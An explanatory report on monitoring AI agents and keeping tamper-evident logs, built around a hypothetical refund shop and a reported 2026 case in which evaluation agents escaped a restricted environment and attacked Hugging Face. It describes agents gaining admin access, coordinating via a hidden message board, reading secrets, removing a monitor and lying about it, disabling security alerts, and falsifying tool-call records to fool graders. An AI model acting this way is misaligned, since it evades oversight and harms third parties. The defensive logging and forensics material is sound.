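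Halts can be far more expensive at an AI developer. After one of its models reached the internet from a closed training environment in September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The expense may tempt people to find a harmless explanation for an alert.

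### Three alerts in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's security tools raised three alerts around the Hugging Face breach. All three were valid. Agents working on an evaluation called ExploitGym were misusing Artifactory, the internal service that supplied them with software packages.

| Alert | What triggered it | What staff did | What the agents did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A sweep of network ports | Traced it to the evaluation and let the run continue | Kept administrator access to Artifactory until 4 July |
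| 5 July | Problems after Artifactory had failed | Took it offline, revoked credentials and blocked known weaknesses | Reached the internet on 8 July, after evaluations had resumed |
| 19 July | Unusual calls to identity services | Began stopping runs after more than five hours | Read 956 stored secrets before the runs stopped |

The June alert is the clearest failure of response. Staff correctly found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network, but the on-call team then advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents had obtained administrator access the evening before, and on 29 June they began executing their own code inside Artifactory. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that an internal team had seen the message board and forbidden internet access a month earlier.

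OpenAI doesn't explain the on-call team's decision. One plausible reason is that the agents' task was to attack software, so a port sweep may have looked like part of the job. Although the information existed, the company says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

The response on 5 July was much stronger. Staff preserved the compromised system's storage, removed the shared credential from new workloads and had a rebuilt Artifactory online about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. But these measures only closed routes the agents had already used and didn't change the agents' behaviour. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the public internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

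On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, took control of the underlying machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 and deleted the account at 00:55 the next day. Dehghantanha proposes time to contain as a security metric for agents. Counting from the alert, it was 5 hours and 34 minutes to the first stopped runs and nearly 13 hours to the deletion of the account. An operator has to choose one definition before an incident, or it will be tempted to report the shorter time afterwards.

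Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticises OpenAI's monitoring for failing to alert the researchers who ran the evaluation. The criticism is fair, and OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in those evaluations. But better detection would have changed little on 27 June, because staff already had the essential facts. Stopping the run that day might have prevented the breach, but this is less certain, because the agents later escaped through a different flaw that a new run might also have found.

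### A deadline for doubt

OpenAI now expects teams paged about an agent's activity to pause it unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Its monitors of agents' reasoning should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. The company is also working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

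Under this rule, a run continues only if someone can show that the alert is wrong, whereas the June run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Responders could not have shown that the alert was wrong on 27 June, because their own investigation had confirmed the activity. OpenAI's planned triggers for escalation also include unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover the message board.

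The rule has so far had one public test that resembles a real emergency. In the September escape, The Tribune reports, OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. That is a great improvement on July, though the account comes from OpenAI. One case also isn't enough to tell how the process would handle several alerts that need review at once.

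Thirty minutes is too long for the shop to wait before acting, because its agents make about 1,200 refunds in that time and refunded money is hard to get back. The gateway should hold suspicious payments at once, which leaves the half-hour for deciding whether to stop more. OpenAI's rule also depends on precise alerts. If the shop applied it to all 2,018 alerts from the single monitor, the agents would hardly ever run. Even 37 pages a day would wear people out, so only alerts at the two highest levels should page anyone. The shop should aim for perhaps one false page a week.

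### Finding what the monitors miss

Staff review every alert, so they can easily measure precision by counting how many were true. Recall is harder to measure because nobody reviews the sessions that raised no alert. The two-stage filter misses about three bad sessions each day.

A random audit is unlikely to find any of them. If the shop reads 1,000 of a day's sessions, it has about a 1.5% chance of including one of the three, so a daily audit would find one about every two months. Reading that many sessions would take 83 hours a day. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the shop would have to read about 126,000 of that day's sessions.

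An audit can find many more missed sessions if it samples from a group where misses are likely. The second monitor clears about 3,980 sessions a day that the first had flagged, and roughly two of them are bad. A daily sample of 1,000 from this group would include a bad session about every other day. But it can't include the one bad session a day that the first monitor didn't flag.

OpenAI checks its first layer by sending a random 5% of the activity that layer did not flag to the second, according to NDTV Profit. At the shop, this would add 9,800 sessions a day to the second monitor's 4,000 and catch a bad session that the first layer missed about once every three weeks. The sample would be an inefficient way to catch individual cases, but it would soon reveal a new fault that affected hundreds of sessions.

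To measure recall, the shop needs planted test cases. It already tests its monitoring model each week on 200 known wrong refunds, and it can send these through the whole filter instead. If the filter flags 171, the estimated recall is 85.5%, with a plausible range of about 80% to 90%. The shop can also see which monitor missed the other 29. If the first monitor flagged 190, it missed ten, and the second missed 19 of those 190.

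Planted cases have to pass through the same logging, filters and queues as real sessions, but the payment service recognises them by a secret mark and pays nothing. The monitors must not have access to the mark. Most planted alerts should be stopped before they reach reviewers. Otherwise they would make up about 40% of the queue, and reviewers would get used to finding far more true alerts than in normal work. Sending reviewers a handful a week is enough to keep testing them.

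The result applies only to the kinds of fault the shop planted, so a recall of 85.5% on overpayments for broken mugs is not evidence of how well a fraud that nobody has imagined would be caught. The shop can widen the range by asking people who don't know the monitors' rules to invent cases. Planted cases may also look artificial. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the topics relevant to its fixed tests. If the shop plants requests for a live agent to handle, the agent may behave better than usual. If it plants finished sessions, the monitor may flag them because they look odd rather than because they are wrong.

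Recorded incidents avoid the second problem because real agents produced them. OpenAI replayed the July incident with its current monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. OpenAI ran this test itself, as it did the two hindsight tests in its August report, and no independent validation of any of the three has been published. The replay also didn't include the people who would have to act on the alert.

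### Testing the path from alert to stop

An alert can also disappear before anyone sees it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal monitoring during two coding tasks. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that in one task, GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor from a user's code and then denied it, and that in the other, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent switched off automatic security alerts on Slack because it applied an earlier instruction not to send messages there. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet, according to Ghaffary's (2026) *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*.

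The Slack case could happen in an ordinary company because it requires only an agent that has access to the alert settings and reads an instruction too broadly. The result would look like a quiet day to the staff. The shop can guard against this by denying its agents access to the alert settings and sending a harmless test alert every hour. A separate program, with its own way to contact the on-call engineer, raises the alarm if a test alert doesn't arrive.

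Monitors also can't flag sessions that never reach them. If 10% of sessions bypass the shop's logging, the filter's recall falls from 85.5% to 77% of all bad sessions. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks examining what fraction of its agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable the monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities. On 16 October, three US agencies, including the standards institute NIST, published voluntary practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of very advanced AI. The Vanguard USA reports that the practices recommend that operators test and attack their own controls before deploying them.

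The shop could run a full drill every few months. It would plant a serious case, let the alert page the on-call engineer without warning, and have the engineer actually stop ten of the 100 instances. It should keep timing the response until the payment service's records show no further refunds from those ten, because a control panel may show an instance as stopped while its last refunds are still queued.

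## Storing logs so that changes and deletions show

Once an alert has stopped the refund agents, the shop has to find out what they did, and it can rely on the log only if nobody has changed it since. IMDA advises making logs immutable but leaves the method open. Immutability is also only one of the properties the shop needs:

| Property | Meaning | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once | Nobody can change or delete an entry during a set period | The entry was false when it arrived, or never arrived |
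| Tamper-evident | An auditor can detect a change or deletion afterwards | The original content may be gone for good |
| True and complete when written | Every entry matches what happened, and no event is missing | Someone changes the log later |

The shop can store its log so that it is write-once and tamper-evident, but no storage method can correct a false entry. Whether the entries are true and complete depends on where the shop captures them.

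### Who might alter a log

An agent might change a log to hide a shortcut, or delete it by accident while tidying up files. An intruder will want to remove traces of the break-in. An administrator might delete the records of a week of wrong refunds before an audit, and usually has the access to do so.

OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to the company's package service in June 2026, so file permissions alone would not have protected a log on that service from them.

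The right protection depends on who might tamper with the logs. Ordinary access controls may keep out the agent, but not the administrator who sets them. With a secret key on the server, the organization can detect changes by an intruder who breaks in later, but not by someone who has had a copy of the key from the start. To detect tampering by its own administrators, the organization needs some evidence that they don't control.

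### Write-once storage

Write-once storage accepts new entries and prevents anyone from changing or deleting them before a set date. Cloud providers offer it as a setting on ordinary storage. At the shop, the gateway could hold a credential that only lets it add entries. The log would be kept in a separate cloud account that neither the agents nor the engineers who run them can administer.

Some storage services offer a mild lock, which selected administrators can remove, and a strict lock, under which nobody can shorten the retention period. Even under the strict lock in Amazon's S3 storage service, closing the account deletes the entries before that period ends. The person who can close the account should therefore not be someone whose mistakes the log would reveal.

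Entries also have no protection until they reach the storage. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, call the delay before an entry is stored the tamper window. Common Linux audit tools queue events and write them to disk later, so an attacker who gains full control fast enough can alter the queue. If the shop's gateway sends its entries every five seconds, up to five seconds of records are exposed. The shop can close the window for the payments that matter most by holding each refund until its entry is safely stored.

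Staff can't edit a mistaken entry in a write-once log. They have to correct it by adding a new entry that refers to it, as bookkeepers do.

### A hash chain over three refunds

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces 32 bytes, and changing a single character of the input gives a completely different result. In a hash chain, each hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

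h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Three refunds would form this chain, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| No. | Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teapot, $35 | H(0000, entry 1) | 7c1e |
| 2 | Mug, $180 | H(7c1e, entry 2) | b904 |
| 3 | Kettle, $60 | H(b904, entry 3) | 2fd8 |

Suppose an administrator changes the $180 to $20. An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets e65a instead of b904. If the administrator replaces b904 with e65a, the third hash no longer matches, because it was calculated from b904. But if the administrator recalculates the third hash too, the whole chain is consistent again. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can rewrite all the later hashes can hide a change.

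The auditor also has to hash exactly the same bytes as the shop did. If one program writes the amount as 35 and another as 35.00, or they order the fields differently, a harmless difference will look like tampering. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype log for AI agents that avoids this problem by using a format with fixed rules for numbers and field order.

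### Publishing the latest hash

A hash chain also can't show that entries are missing from its end. If the administrator deletes the third refund and its hash, the first two entries still match their hashes, and nothing in them indicates that a third existed.

The shop can make both the rewritten chain and the missing end detectable by sending the latest hash to someone outside its control. If an auditor received "3 entries, latest hash 2fd8" at noon, neither a rewritten log nor a shortened one will match that record. The auditor learns nothing about the customers from the hash.

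Entries written since the last hash was published can still be changed or deleted without detection. The shop writes 1.6 million records a day, eight for each of 200,000 sessions. If it publishes a hash every minute, up to about 1,100 records are unprotected at any time, including about 40 refunds.

Publication also makes it hard to keep two sets of books. The shop could copy the log after the second refund, continue the two copies differently, and show one to its auditor and the other to a customer. Each version would have a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues included such forks when they tampered with a log of 10,000 entries, making each kind of change at ten positions:

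| Protection | Edits detected | Deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hash chain | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Hash chain and Merkle trees | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The same, with published hashes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

None of the protections raised a false alarm. The chain alone missed changes to the final entry because Agent Flight Recorder stores each entry's hash in the next entry, and no entry follows the last one. The test also made edits and deletions easier for the chain to detect, because the simulated attacker did not recalculate the later hashes. An attacker who recalculated everything stored on the server would have gone undetected until someone compared the log with a published hash.

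The shop can choose between several ways of publishing. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare them by whom an outsider has to trust:

| What happens to the latest hash | Whom an outsider must trust | Who can check an entry |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in-house | The shop | The shop |
| The shop signs it and hands it over | Whoever holds the signing key | Anyone with the matching public key |
| It goes into a transparency log, a public list that only grows | The operator of the list | Anyone with a proof for the entry |
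| A timestamping authority signs it with the time | The authority | Anyone with the authority's certificate |
| It goes onto a public blockchain | Nobody in particular, so long as the chain keeps running | Anyone with a proof for the entry |

According to the paper, a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits. If two companies have already agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A blockchain is worth using when the companies have not agreed on a neutral party.

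At the fees assumed in the paper, publishing a hash once a minute would cost the shop about $3.30 a day on a cheap secondary network and about $9,900 a day on Ethereum's main network. For disputes over broken mugs, the shop and its courier could instead email each other their latest hash every hour.

An operator can also delay publishing a hash until it has altered the log, so someone outside the organization has to notice when an expected hash doesn't arrive.

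### Proving one entry among a million

Suppose a customer wants proof that the log contains a particular refund. With a hash chain, the customer would also need the later entries to recalculate the chain up to the published hash. For an early entry in a log of a million 4 KB records, that could mean 4 GB of other people's data.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much smaller by combining hashes in pairs. With the three refunds, it works like this:

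1. Hash each refund separately to get a, b and c. The hashes have to form pairs, so Agent Flight Recorder uses the last one twice.
2. Hash the pairs to get p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, c).
3. Hash the results to get the root, r = H(p, q), and publish it.

To prove that the $180 refund is in the log, the shop gives the customer the refund's record and the hashes a and q. The customer hashes the record to get b, combines a and b to get p, and combines p and q to get r. If r matches the published root, the record is in the log. The customer sees only hashes of the other two refunds.

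The proof that an entry is in the log grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

Agent Flight Recorder builds a new Merkle tree for every 100 entries and links each root to the previous one, as in a hash chain. If someone removes a whole group of 100, the next root's link no longer matches the root before it. A Merkle proof shows that an entry was in the log when the shop published the root, but not that the shop logged every refund.

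### Keys that change and disappear

Secret keys can protect entries during the interval before the next publication. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described the principle in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (1997). The server uses a key to compute a tag for each entry, then replaces the key and erases the old one. If the key changes after every entry, the three refunds go like this:

| Step | Key in use | What the server does |
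|---|---|---|
| Refund 1 | k1 | Computes a tag from k1 and the entry, sets k2 = H(k1), erases k1 |
| Refund 2 | k2 | Computes a tag from k2 and the entry, sets k3 = H(k2), erases k2 |
| Refund 3 | k3 | Computes a tag from k3 and the entry, sets k4 = H(k3), erases k3 |

An intruder who takes over the server after the second refund finds only k3. A hash can't be reversed, so the intruder can't work out k2 to make a valid tag for an altered second refund. The auditor kept a copy of k1 and can calculate every key from it to check the tags.

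The intruder can still write whatever they like from the third refund onwards. The method also fails against anyone who has k1, so the auditor should create that key and the shop's administrators should never keep a copy.

Separate tags, like a hash chain, don't reveal when someone cuts off the end of the log. The intruder could delete the second refund and claim that the log stopped after the first. Nitro, a Linux logging system by Zhao and colleagues, addresses this by keeping one running tag in memory that covers all entries so far and overwriting it with each new entry. To shorten the log undetected, the intruder would need the running tag as it stood after the first refund, which has since been overwritten.

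Nitro occasionally saves an encrypted copy of the running tag so that an auditor can narrow down where a change occurred. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored its tags unencrypted, so an intruder could delete recent entries and then restore an old tag. QuickLog2, also an earlier system, saved no intermediate tags, so an auditor could tell that a batch had changed but not which entry.

### What the protection costs

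A tamper-evident log would add little time or storage to a system like the shop's. In tests on mostly synthetic agent sessions, Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry. These figures are totals, although the paper describes them as what the system adds. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per entry. The shop would store about 380 MB more a day, or 6% on top of its 6.4 GB.

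About one entry in a hundred takes much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder then has to complete a tree and sign its root. A working system could do this in the background.

Nitro records a much faster stream of events, the requests programs make to the operating system. These records can show what happens inside a script, which a tool log may miss. Under heavy load, however, tamper-evident logging at this level can use a lot of processor time. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, QuickLog2 used between 15.9% and 895.1% as much processor time as the workload it was recording. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better in realistic ones.

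The same tests found that other loggers lost 31% to 98% of their entries under load, while Nitro lost almost none. An auditor can miss such losses, because if a logger drops entries before it computes their tags, the remaining entries will pass every check. The shop should therefore check that it has as many entries as it expected, as well as verifying the ones it has. It should also be careful with Nitro-R, a variant that cuts processor time by a further 34% on average by discarding redundant entries, because an investigator may later disagree about which entries were redundant.

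*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that defends against a different party, the cloud provider. Omega runs agents inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the provider can't read or alter it. The agents have no direct access to the network or the disk, so every request goes through Omega, which checks it against a policy and logs the action and the decision.

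Before an entry goes to ordinary storage, Omega encrypts it and adds a number from a counter that can only go up. If the cloud provider replaces the log with yesterday's copy, the last number in it will be lower than the counter's current value. Omega also sends the user the relevant part of the log with each result, and cryptographic evidence that a genuine Omega system produced it, so the user has a copy that the operator can't take back.

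Omega's agents took on average 7% longer per step than agents in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than agents in containers, a lighter form of isolation. These figures cover the whole system, including encrypted memory on the graphics processor, and Bodea and colleagues give no separate figure for the log. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds. The prototype ran without the internal barriers meant to keep agents away from Omega's own software. A small measurement suggests that the barriers would add very little delay, but the speed tests don't show how well they would stop an agent that tried to break through.

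### Ordinary logs and audit evidence

Engineers write ordinary logs for themselves, trust the people who keep them, and can delete entries that no longer seem useful. An auditor, a court or a customer may have no reason to trust the organization running the agent, so it has to write its audit records for readers who will question them. Tallam (2026) draws this distinction in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*: "Audit is not logging tagged for compliance". Tallam works for a company that sells AI infrastructure, but the distinction doesn't depend on any product.

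Besides details like those the shop already records for each tool call, Agent Flight Recorder stores hashes of the documents the agent read and of the software that was running. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for a particular policy check. A text search of the plain log returned 79 results, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured field returned only the correct one. They wrote the incident and the questions themselves. They also compared their system with a very basic log, and a good commercial tool would probably have done better than the text search.

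The shop planned to keep all refund sessions but only a tenth of the uneventful ones. If it chains full records as they arrive and later discards most of the uneventful sessions, the gaps will look like tampering.

Agent Flight Recorder suggests a solution, because its chain contains only small records, each with a hash of the full content, which is stored separately. The shop could delete the content of an uneventful session and leave the small record in the chain, so an auditor would see that the session had existed and that its content was gone. At 512 bytes each, a day's small records would take up about 0.8 GB.

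Agent Flight Recorder deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning varies between models, raises privacy and property questions, and may be off limits for customers to log under the provider's rules. These are good reasons for the shop not to give the reasoning to the other side in a dispute, but weaker reasons not to keep it at all, especially given what agents wrote in their reasoning before the attack on Hugging Face.

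### When the entry itself is false

All of these methods protect false entries as well as true ones. Suppose an agent pays $180 but gets $20 recorded in the log. The shop then chains the entry, publishes the hash and locks the storage for six months. An auditor can use these protections to confirm that the $20 entry was never altered, but not to discover that the agent paid $180.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents that OpenAI had been testing when some of them attacked Hugging Face in July. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found false records of tool calls in at least 96 of them, about 7%. All the cases METR saw were small tests, but it could not rule out larger ones, which would have been harder to notice. It expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its automated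 search missed some cases.

The agents wanted to fool the program they thought would score their work. METR found no case in which they said they were trying to deceive people. They discussed the falsification openly in their reasoning, which they showed little interest in changing. So in these transcripts, the reasoning was better evidence of tampering than the tool records.

OpenAI confirms in its own report that models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of what they had done, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see.

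The two claims are hard to fit together, because METR found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Different copies.** OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a cleaner record than the one METR received. METR's own guess points the other way. It assumed that a scoring model would have read the kind of transcript that METR had.
- **No reader.** According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test didn't use a model to look for cheating in the transcripts, and OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't active in those tests. A false entry can't mislead a grader that never reads it.
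- **A different meaning of "affected".** OpenAI may mean that no agent altered a stored log. METR likewise found no evidence that agents had managed to change past entries by 13 July. But a log can remain unaltered and still contain a false result that it received in the first place.

METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report when it published its own, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside its task. METR's finding still deserves more weight on whether false entries existed, because it describes specific examples, while OpenAI gives a general assurance about attempts it noticed. METR's evidence doesn't contradict OpenAI on whether those entries misled anyone.

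### Capturing events outside the agent's reach

In the July transcripts, some agents could edit or delete log files inside their own working environment, and a few tried. They recognised that these files were not the real record, which OpenAI kept elsewhere. This separation protected existing entries in the record but didn't guarantee that new ones were true, because some agents had gained influence over what the record received.

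The shop therefore has to keep both the system that records events and the log storage out of the agent's reach. The gateway should run on a separate machine, under credentials that the agent never sees, and the payment service should send its receipts straight to the log. To hide the $180 refund, an agent would then have to falsify both the gateway's entry and the receipt so that they matched.

Omega's design follows this principle, but it can record only what a tool returned, and a dishonest tool can return a false answer.

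Agent Flight Recorder also depends on a gateway, and completeness is not one of its stated goals. The log will not show an action that bypasses the gateway or an entry that the operator suppresses before it enters the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. This would make it harder for an operator to secretly switch off recording, but they haven't built it yet. Until then, the daily comparison with payment receipts remains the shop's most practical test of completeness.

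### How long to keep logs, and who may read them

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically (Article 12). Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise (Articles 19 and 26). Authorities can demand access to a provider's logs if they give reasons (Article 21). As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, Article 12 doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection, so a company could comply with a log that its administrators can edit.

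These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date is for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and the 2028 date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

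A refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the shop can choose its own retention periods within data protection and accounting law. Six months is a reasonable minimum for full sessions. It makes sense to keep refund records for as long as a customer or bank can dispute the payment. When the shop deletes the oldest part of a chain, it should keep the last hash of that part so that auditors can still check the rest.

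Longer retention puts more private messages at risk, so the shop also needs to limit who can read them. A reviewer who has to open a conversation should get access to that session only, and the system should log who opened it and why. Agent Flight Recorder supports such limited access by encrypting each entry with its own key. An auditor who investigates three entries out of a thousand gets three keys and can't calculate the others.

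Customers also need access to the logs. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest what an agent did on their behalf. They found few documented systems that reliably allow this, trace each action to a person and keep it within what that person delegated. EU data protection law already gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. The shop could give a customer the record of a disputed refund, with a Merkle proof as evidence that it was written before the complaint.

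### Erasing data from a log that nobody can change

The same law gives people a right to have their data erased in many cases. Entries in a write-once log can't be deleted, so the usual solution is to encrypt each entry before storing it and keep the keys somewhere else. Destroying an entry's key makes that entry unreadable, but its hash stays in the chain, so the other entries can still be verified.

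Deleting an entry's key does not keep the entry unreadable if the shop can calculate the key again. Agent Flight Recorder calculates each entry's key from a key for its group of 100 entries, and calculates the group key from one master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator has to destroy or replace the group key. But destroying it would also make the other 99 entries unreadable unless the shop encrypted them again first, and anyone who still had the master secret could recalculate the group key.

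An independent random key for each session would suit the shop better. At 32 bytes each, keys for 200,000 sessions a day add up to 6.4 MB daily, or about 1.2 GB in six months. To erase a customer's data, the shop would destroy the keys for that customer's sessions, including any copies in backups.

Some information can remain after the shop destroys the key. The small records in the chain may still contain times and tool names that someone could link to a person. A hash can also reveal a short, predictable entry, because anyone can hash every plausible refund amount and order number until one matches. The shop can prevent this by adding random data to each entry before hashing it, then destroying that data along with the key. It is unsettled whether the result legally counts as erasure. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that it depends on the jurisdiction, the remaining metadata and the retention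 policy, and they do not claim that their method is legally sufficient.

The right to erasure also has exceptions, such as when the shop must keep the data under another law or needs them for a legal claim. The shop should therefore encrypt payment details separately from the conversation. It could then destroy a customer's messages on request and keep the amount and date of the payment for its accounts.

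If keys can be erased, an administrator who wants to hide a week of wrong refunds can destroy the keys to those sessions instead of altering the log. The shop should require two people to approve each erasure, block erasure for sessions under investigation, and record every destroyed key in the chain with the reason and both approvers' names. An auditor who finds 300 erased refund sessions from one week can then check whether 300 customers asked for the erasures.

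## Reconstructing an incident from the logs

In this invented case, the shop's daily comparison of receipts shows on a Wednesday that 120 customers received the same refund twice the day before, at a cost of $4,200. All the extra payments went out between 10:05 and 11:45, when the agents made about 4,000 refunds. The new instructions that the shop gave the agents at 10:00 account for at most eight of the 120 cases, though the staff suspect them because of the timing.

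The order of the investigation matters, because a hasty repair can destroy records that the investigators need later:

1. Copy the evidence before repairing anything.
2. Check that nobody has changed the records and that none are missing.
3. Decide which sessions to include, by a rule that someone else could apply.
4. Merge all the records into one timeline.
5. Find out which agent, program or person took each action, and on whose behalf.
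6. Compare the agent's account with receipts from outside.
7. Test possible causes by running the sessions again.
8. Write down what the records can't settle.

### Copying before repairing

Restarting the agent program to stop the double payments may clear queues and temporary files that show how the payments happened. The gateway can instead hold new refunds while someone copies the queues, the temporary files and Tuesday's log, which is only 6.4 GB. The copy should also include both versions of the instructions, each tool's settings, the payment service's receipts and the exact model name.

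When OpenAI took its compromised package service, Artifactory, offline on 5 July 2026, staff preserved its storage. The next day they switched to an empty version, which erased the messages agents had been leaving there for one another, according to METR. METR saw one transcript from before the switch and none of the messages from 26 June to 6 July, so it had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps took place during that period.

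On 20 July, OpenAI copied the messages from the attack itself. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the servers that held those messages. METR found that agents had tried to delete or edit messages. It found no attempt that succeeded, but it couldn't rule out changes on 19 July.

Hugging Face had none of these records. Its best evidence came from a rented sandbox elsewhere, which the agents had taken over and used to run the attack. According to the company's summary of its investigation, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox while working to stop the intrusion. It then matched the commands in them to its own platform's logs.

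This produced about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The count includes only actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher.

### Checking for gaps

The shop first compares its copy of the log with the hashes it has published, which would reveal any changes made after publication. It needs a separate test to check whether the log was complete to begin with.

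METR randomly selected 100 of the messages the agents had sent one another, then had AI agents search its transcripts for the tool call that wrote each one. They found the call for 93 messages. For six more, they found the likely author but not the call, usually because the transcript broke off early or a restart had wiped part of it. They couldn't identify the author of the remaining message. METR concluded that it had transcripts for the agents that wrote well over 95% of the messages, but that those transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the activity.

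The shop can run the same test by drawing 100 of Tuesday's receipts and looking in the log for the call behind each. If it finds all 100, the share of payments without a recorded call is probably below 3%. The test can't reveal missing records of calls that didn't lead to a payment.

### Choosing the sessions

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research shows how much depends on this choice. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

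| Visit | Data | What the visit added |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; all the messages, late on the last day | A draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, and all the messages | Approximate times, links between messages and agents, and signs that most of the activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had | The order of the agents' main projects, and the falsified tool calls |

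The transcripts from the first visit held only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address. For the third visit, it used a much simpler rule and included every transcript from the right dates and evaluation that contained the address of the agents' message board. A search for known steps tends to miss activity the investigators don't yet know about. METR found the falsified tool calls only after the selection had changed, although by then it had also improved its search for deception.

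Investigators at the shop should start by collecting every order with more than one receipt. An engineer who suspected a network fault might instead collect every session with a timed-out refund call, but that would find only 112 of the 120 double payments, because the other eight had another cause. The investigators should then add the 188 sessions where a refund call timed out but the customer was paid only once, which show how often a time-out is harmless.

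### Building one timeline

The shop's records have times and parent links, so merging them mostly requires correcting for the payment service's slow clock. In 112 sessions, the merged timeline looks like the teapot's, where the program repeated a payment call that had already gone through.

In the other eight, both calls succeed, several minutes apart. Between them, the customer writes that the money hasn't arrived.

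METR had a harder job, because its transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. It looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. It then estimated the times in between by counting steps. If a known time t1 belongs to step a and a known time t2 to step b, the estimate for step k is:

t = t1 + (t2 − t1) × (k − a) / (b − a)

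Suppose step 40 happened at 10:00 and step 60 at 10:10. The formula gives 10:02:30 for step 45. This estimate relies on all steps being equally long, so it would be badly wrong if step 41 alone took nine minutes.

METR tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each one from the neighbouring times. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test also drew disproportionately on parts of the transcripts with many known times. Recording the time of every call, as the shop does, makes this estimation unnecessary.

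A timeline becomes more convincing when separate records agree. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives Hugging Face's daily count of actions. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 of about 17,600 actions. METR counted the agents' messages from OpenAI's records, and these peaked on the same day.

OpenAI reports that on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them, but METR reports two working credentials in what seems to be the same discovery. Neither organization explains the difference, which matters to anyone who has to confirm that all the leaked credentials have been replaced.

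### Who acted, and for whom

The shop's records show "Agent calls issue_refund" twice in each of the 120 sessions, but the model didn't always choose the second call. In the 112 sessions with a time-out, no model record appears between the two calls, so the program repeated the first one by itself. In the other eight, the model read the customer's message and chose to pay again.

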